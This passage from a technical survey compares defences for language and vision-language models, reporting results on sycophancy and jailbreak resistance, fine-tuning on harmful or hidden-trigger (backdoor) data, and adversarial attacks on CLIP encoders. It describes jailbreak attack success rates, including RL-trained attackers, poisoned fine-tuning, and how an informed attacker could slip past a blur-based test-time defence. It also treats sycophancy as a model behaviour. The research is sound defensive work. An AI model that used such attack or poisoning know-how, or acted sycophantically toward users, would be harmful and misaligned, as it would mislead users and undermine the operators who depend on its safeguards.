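The average covers all layers *l* and the tokens *t* that both prompts share at the end. Training diverged when Irpan's group tried to match every position. Before training, they tested the idea by copying the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the manipulated prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer gave only 65%.

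They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on question sets with an added user opinion, then tested on MMLU questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The last three columns give accuracy on unmodified MMLU:

| Model | Avoids sycophancy, original | ACT | BCT | MMLU, original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
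| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Both methods work about equally well here, with little or no loss of knowledge. Gemini improves the least, but it was the least sycophantic to begin with.

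For jailbreaks, the training set contained harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in manipulated form. The test used two sets of attacks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. The table gives one of each:

| Model | ClearHarm success, original | ACT | BCT | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered, original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
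| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT stops many more jailbreaks than ACT, but ACT refuses fewer harmless prompts. BCT's advantage on jailbreaks resembles the results on CLIP, where prediction matching gave higher robust accuracy in every comparison. ACT is at a disadvantage, though, because its loss leaves out the activations on the manipulated part of the prompt. The two losses also change the model differently. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations further apart while making the outputs agree. Combining the losses on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

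The 25-point drop on Gemini is large even for a test with only 105 prompts. Irpan's group chose the training settings using a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. They also left harmless prompts out of the jailbreak training, so the loss did not reflect the original model's tendency to answer them. They expect adding such prompts would help.

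The results can depend heavily on which model wrote the target answers. Training Gemini against sycophancy on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiment, however, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash preserved more helpfulness than training it on its own answers. After training on the 2.0 Flash answers, the model answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, but ClearHarm attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time.

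Consistency training can also spread bad behaviour, because it uses the original model's answer as the target even if that answer is harmful. Irpan's group guarded against this by keeping only prompts that the original model handled safely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is about this danger. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) raises the concern that a model may learn to ignore hints in general, including those it should consider.

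### Learning from the model's own answers

In BCT, the model sees only good answers, written before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training answer the manipulated prompt itself. The frozen reference then scores each token of that answer as a response to the plain prompt:

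$$L = \sum_t \Big[\log p\big(y_t\,|\,x',y_{<t}\big) - \log q\big(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}\big)\Big], \qquad y \sim p(\cdot\,|\,x')$$

On average, this is the KL divergence with the fine-tuned model first, as in confidence-aware weighting. BCT uses the opposite order. The model gets feedback on its current mistakes, but it has to generate new answers at every step, which takes more compute.

Across three models, the average rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with the new method, OPCT. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of new jailbreaks. Han's group then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Attackers succeeded on 97% of harmful requests against undefended models. With BCT, the success rate was about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, and with OPCT it was 0% and 1%. The size of OPCT's advantage is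 uncertain because the abstract gives BCT's average defence rate as 87%, while the results section implies about 95%.

The difference in side effects is clearer. Jailbreak training with BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while OPCT preserved much of its ability. After sycophancy training, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with BCT and no more than about 7 with OPCT.

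The reference can also receive more information than the model in training. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the reference a relevant safety fact, such as a choking hazard for small children, and trained the other model to mention the hazard without being given that fact. OPCT did better than training on fixed answers in two of three models and equally well in the third. OPCT also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more harmless prompts.

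### Harmful training data

A frozen reference can also protect a model when the attacker supplies the fine-tuning data. Customers who fine-tune a company's model may submit examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests. A strong penalty for diverging from the original model blocks this, but it also blocks legitimate learning.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the penalty with the estimated risk *s* of each batch, which runs from 0 to 1:

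$$L = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

For example, if β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.9 gets β = 0.82 and one with a risk of 0.1 gets β = 0.18. Either another language model estimates the risk by judging the answers, or a simple classifier estimates it from the reference model's activations before the reference model writes anything. The classifier ranked a harmful example above a harmless one more than 90% of the time.

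Goel and colleagues tried three kinds of malicious data. The figures are average rates of compliance with harmful requests:

| Training data | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Risk-dependent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, five models | 3.9% | 96.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| Examples of total obedience, five models | 2.0% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Hidden trigger, four models | – | 92.5% | 38.4% | 10.4% |

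The last row leaves out Phi-3.5-mini, which hardly learned the trigger even under ordinary fine-tuning. The first row is little evidence for the value of a changing weight, because all its data are harmful, so a high fixed penalty would do almost as well. The risk-dependent penalty has its clearest advantage on the trigger data, which mix refusals with harmful answers.

Staying close to the reference model also preserves its faults. Without the trigger, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18.9% of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the trigger data, half of which consists of refusals, lowered this to 2.7%, but fine-tuning with the risk-dependent penalty lowered it only to 12.7%. The defence also depends on who runs the training, since an attacker with a copy of the weights can leave the penalty out.

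## Do other methods keep clean accuracy better?

Large-scale adversarial pretraining probably keeps clean accuracy better, but it takes far more compute. A LLaVA model built on an encoder trained this way scores only about 5% lower on clean images than one built on the original CLIP, and it resists attacks much better than one built on FARE. Methods that adjust only CLIP's early layers, or that correct images at test time, have reported clean accuracy within about three points of the original. Their robustness is much less certain, because the published attacks don't seem to have been designed against the defended model.

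### Mixing two sets of weights

The simplest way to limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights is to move them part of the way back afterwards. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ<sub>r</sub> for the robust ones, weight interpolation uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_r$$

Each value of α between 0 and 1 gives a different model without further training, so one robust model yields a range of compromises. A reference loss needs a new training run for each weight on the reference term.

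Averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged if the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but always returns zero if they are the average, (0, 0). A mismatch this severe is unlikely here, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. But a halfway model could still lose more robustness than it gains in clean accuracy, so each mixture must be tested separately under attack.

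### Changing only the early layers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, tried an all-or-nothing version of this mixing, replacing the original CLIP's modules with FARE's one after another, starting from the input. On Caltech-256, swapping only the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Swapping the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. On pictures of flowers, clean accuracy kept falling as more of the deeper layers came from FARE. They conclude that the early layers provide most of the robustness and that changes to the deeper ones mostly cause overfitting.

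Their method, R-Adapt, therefore freezes all of CLIP's weights and intervenes only at the start. It blurs the image slightly to remove fine detail, then changes the output *h* of the first attention module to

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

Here *A* is an "anchor" that is the same for every image. In the best version, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, so the module's output depends only weakly on the image. The image still reaches the later layers through a connection that bypasses the module. The anchor can come from passing a plain white image through the original CLIP or a robust model such as FARE, or from training only *A* on attacked images.

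The averages over 16 datasets, with training and test budgets of 4/255, were:

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 1.28 million | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 1.28 million | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from the original CLIP | None | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | None beyond FARE's | 64.5% | 55.6% |
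| R-Adapt, trained anchor | 2,000 | 67.0% | 57.2% |

On clean images, the trained anchor costs 2.8 points on average, though about nine points on both food and satellite pictures.

The robust accuracies are hard to believe. FARE loses only 3.4 points under a 4/255 attack in these tests, but it lost about 30 in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, which used a smaller encoder and a different set of datasets. Nie's group label the last column AutoAttack, but it matches their results for APGD-CE, which is only one of the attacks in AutoAttack. Ordinary PGD should be the weaker attack, yet it does more damage, lowering the trained anchor's accuracy to 53.5% and the training-free version's to 39.2%.

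The attacked images may have been made to fool the original CLIP, which may also explain FARE's odd scores in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. If so, any change near the input, even a blur, could make the attack fail. This would explain why swapping a single layer seemed to add so much robustness, and it would leave little support for the conclusion about early layers. The blur and the anchor are both differentiable, so an attacker could run PGD through them without any special technique. Until someone reports such a test, R-Adapt's clean accuracy isn't evidence of a better trade-off, since the undefended CLIP has even higher clean accuracy.

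### Updating a small share of the weights

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) train only the weights with the largest gradients. They first run one pass of adversarial training and add up the absolute gradient of each weight. They then train the top 5% and leave the others at their pretrained values. In a ViT-B network on CIFAR-10, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total absolute gradient.

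These weights matter for robustness. Setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the network needs these weights for ordinary images too.

Leaving 95% of the weights alone doesn't preserve clean accuracy, however. At a budget of 8/255, the results were:

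| Network and dataset | Clean, all weights | Clean, sparse | AutoAttack, all weights | AutoAttack, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 82.55% | 41.16% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09% | 78.13% | 40.53% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% | 67.37% | 35.92% | 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14% | 62.60% | 22.58% | 21.80% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82% | 54.40% | 14.92% | 14.34% |

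Full training beats sparse training on both measures in every row but the first. In every row, sparse training gives more robustness than LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. Sparse training uses about 15% less peak memory than full training but is no faster, because each step still computes every gradient.

The results vary slightly with the loss function. With TRADES, sparse training reached 87.0% clean accuracy, compared with 86.2% for full training, and was 0.3 points less robust under AutoAttack. All these networks were tested mainly on the dataset they were trained on, where forgetting matters least. The experiments didn't include a CLIP encoder, which might benefit more from frozen weights on unfamiliar datasets.

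*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues) compared seven ways of updating a network during fine-tuning without adversarial training, and tracked accuracy under PGD at 1/255 on five datasets. On Caltech-256, this robust accuracy rose to about 25% in the first 400 steps, then fell to about 10% as clean accuracy approached 90%. Stopping early can therefore keep some robustness, though far less than adversarial training provides.

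For each method, Li's group computed the area under the Pareto front of clean and robust accuracy, which is larger when a method offers better compromises:

| Weights updated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Final layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
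| LoRA matrices | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Small added modules (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. But BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on the three harder datasets and well ahead on CIFAR-10, so it looks like the safer choice overall. A sixth dataset, DomainNet, tested changes of style, such as from photographs to drawings. Updating all the weights gave the highest accuracy on the new styles, 73%, and updating only the final layer gave the lowest, 61%.

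LoRA beats full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets here, but it was less accurate on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in the adversarial experiments. The ranking from ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to hold for adversarial training.

### Correcting images at test time

A defence can also leave the model unchanged and try to repair each image before classification. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) relies on the observation that most attacks on CLIP use fine detail. Blurring an ordinary photograph hardly changes its embedding, but blurring an attacked one changes it a lot. CSR handles each image as follows:

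1. Blur the image and compare its embedding with that of the unblurred image. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, classify the image as it is.
2. Otherwise, treat the image as attacked and look for a correction δ of at most 4/255 per pixel. Three gradient steps increase the following score, where *x*<sub>low</sub> is the blurred image:

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

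3. Classify the corrected image with the highest score.

The correction moves the embedding towards that of the blurred image and away from where the attack left it. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, average clean accuracy on 16 datasets was 62.9%, compared with 63.6% for the undefended model. Accuracy under 10-step PGD at 1/255 rose from about 1% to 58.1%, but reached only 40.6% with the smaller ViT-B/32.

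CSR requires no training, but it makes classification slower. On one graphics card, the undefended model took 3.4 milliseconds per image. CSR took 4.2 milliseconds for a clean image and 26.2 for an attacked one, so someone sending only attacked images could make the system do almost eight times as much work as the undefended model. A fine-tuned encoder does not slow classification.

The published tests don't include an attacker who knows about the correction and tries to defeat it, and the results suggest that this omission matters. On aircraft, CSR was correct on 22.7% of clean images and 31.2% of attacked ones. The CSR paper suggests that the correction exploits information about the decision boundary contained in attacked images. An attacker who uses the true label to push an image away from its class also reveals the direction of that class. CSR pushes the image back, so it benefits from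 the attacker's knowledge of the true label. An attacker who knew about CSR would avoid revealing that direction.

Such an attacker could look for an image that fools CLIP while keeping the similarity in step 1 above 0.85, so that no correction takes place. This might require a larger perturbation. In the same paper, attacks restricted to coarse patterns needed 16/255 to do as much damage as unrestricted ones did at 2/255. But the attacker needn't remove all fine detail, only enough to pass the test. An attack that changes an image's overall colours already reduces CSR's accuracy on ImageNet to 3.7%. That attack isn't subject to the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so it is a different threat from those that FARE and TeCoA address.

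Malik and colleagues tested a simpler defence against a better-informed attacker. They added random noise to the images that LLaVA received through the original CLIP encoder. LLaVA's performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. The gains didn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so they recommend noise only where attackers lack that knowledge.

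### Adversarial pretraining at large scale

Fine-tuning has to add robustness to an encoder that has already learned fragile features. The alternative is to train on attacked images throughout pretraining, using web-scale image and text data. Malik's group tested several published encoders of this kind, called AdvXL, in LLaVA.

They first devised a cheap test of whether a robust encoder would suit a language model. It learns a single matrix *W* that maps the robust encoder's features φ<sub>r</sub> into the embedding space of a frozen CLIP encoder φ<sub>c</sub>, by minimising

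$$1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

This is feature matching with a frozen reference, except that only the matrix changes. The researchers then used CLIP's text encoder to classify images from the mapped features under 10-step PGD attacks at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders remained accurate across many datasets, while encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone were much less accurate.

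The results in LLaVA followed the same pattern. Captioning scores are CIDEr averages over two datasets, question-answering scores are average accuracies over four, and the attack is the staged one at 8/255:

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
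| FARE | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pairs only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, so its advantage over FARE doesn't come from a larger network. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H scored 100.0 on clean captions, almost matching the original, and 44.2 under attack. AdvXL-H is the same size as AdvXLCLIP-H but had a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet, and it scored 17 points lower on clean captions and 11 lower under attack. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels seems to damage even an encoder that is already robust.

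Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on both images and texts is essential and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison can't separate the effect of texts from the effect of scale, because the encoders trained without texts also had far less training data. Adversarially training an encoder on a web-scale set of images without texts would be a better test.

### Training costs and combinations

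The TRAG paper measured the computing resources needed to fine-tune a ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet, using each method's own settings. Its main experiments ran on two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

| Method | Passes through ImageNet | Total time | Peak memory per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 2 | 3.0 hours | 6.0 GiB |
| QT-AFT | 2 | 3.3 hours | 6.0 GiB |
| TeCoA | 10 | 4.1 hours | 4.8 GiB |
| TRAG | 5 | 4.1 hours | 7.3 GiB |
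| AGFT | 10 | 4.6 hours | 5.4 GiB |
| PMG-AFT | 10 | 6.2 hours | 8.0 GiB |
| TGA-ZSR | 10 | 7.4 hours | 8.2 GiB |

A frozen reference can add little training time. AGFT, which gives its reference only clean images, took 12% longer per pass than TeCoA, while PMG-AFT took 51% longer. TGA-ZSR took the longest but had lower clean accuracy than every other method with a reference.

Pretraining CLIP adversarially without shortcuts would take about a thousand times as much compute as FARE, because FARE needs only 0.2% of CLIP's original training compute, while even a one-step attack roughly doubles the compute for each pretraining update. Users can avoid this by downloading the published AdvXL encoders, but they then have to retrain LLaVA to work with them, whereas a FARE encoder works with the existing model.

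Most of these methods could work alongside a reference loss. Weight interpolation can start from any trained FARE or TRAG model. Sparse training can restrict the updates under any loss, though Wang and colleagues tried it only with losses that have no frozen reference. R-Adapt can take its anchor from FARE, or could train the anchor to match the original CLIP's embeddings instead of labels. Test-time noise helps robust encoders less, because attacks move their features much less.

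The most promising combination may be an adversarially pretrained encoder as the frozen reference and a penalty for moving away from it. When Malik's group trained LLaVA on attacked images with AdvXLCLIP-L as its encoder, the caption score under attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5 with the encoder frozen, but fell to 35.1 when the encoder was trained too. The penalty might let the encoder adapt without losing its robustness, much as Shafahi's group found with small classifiers.
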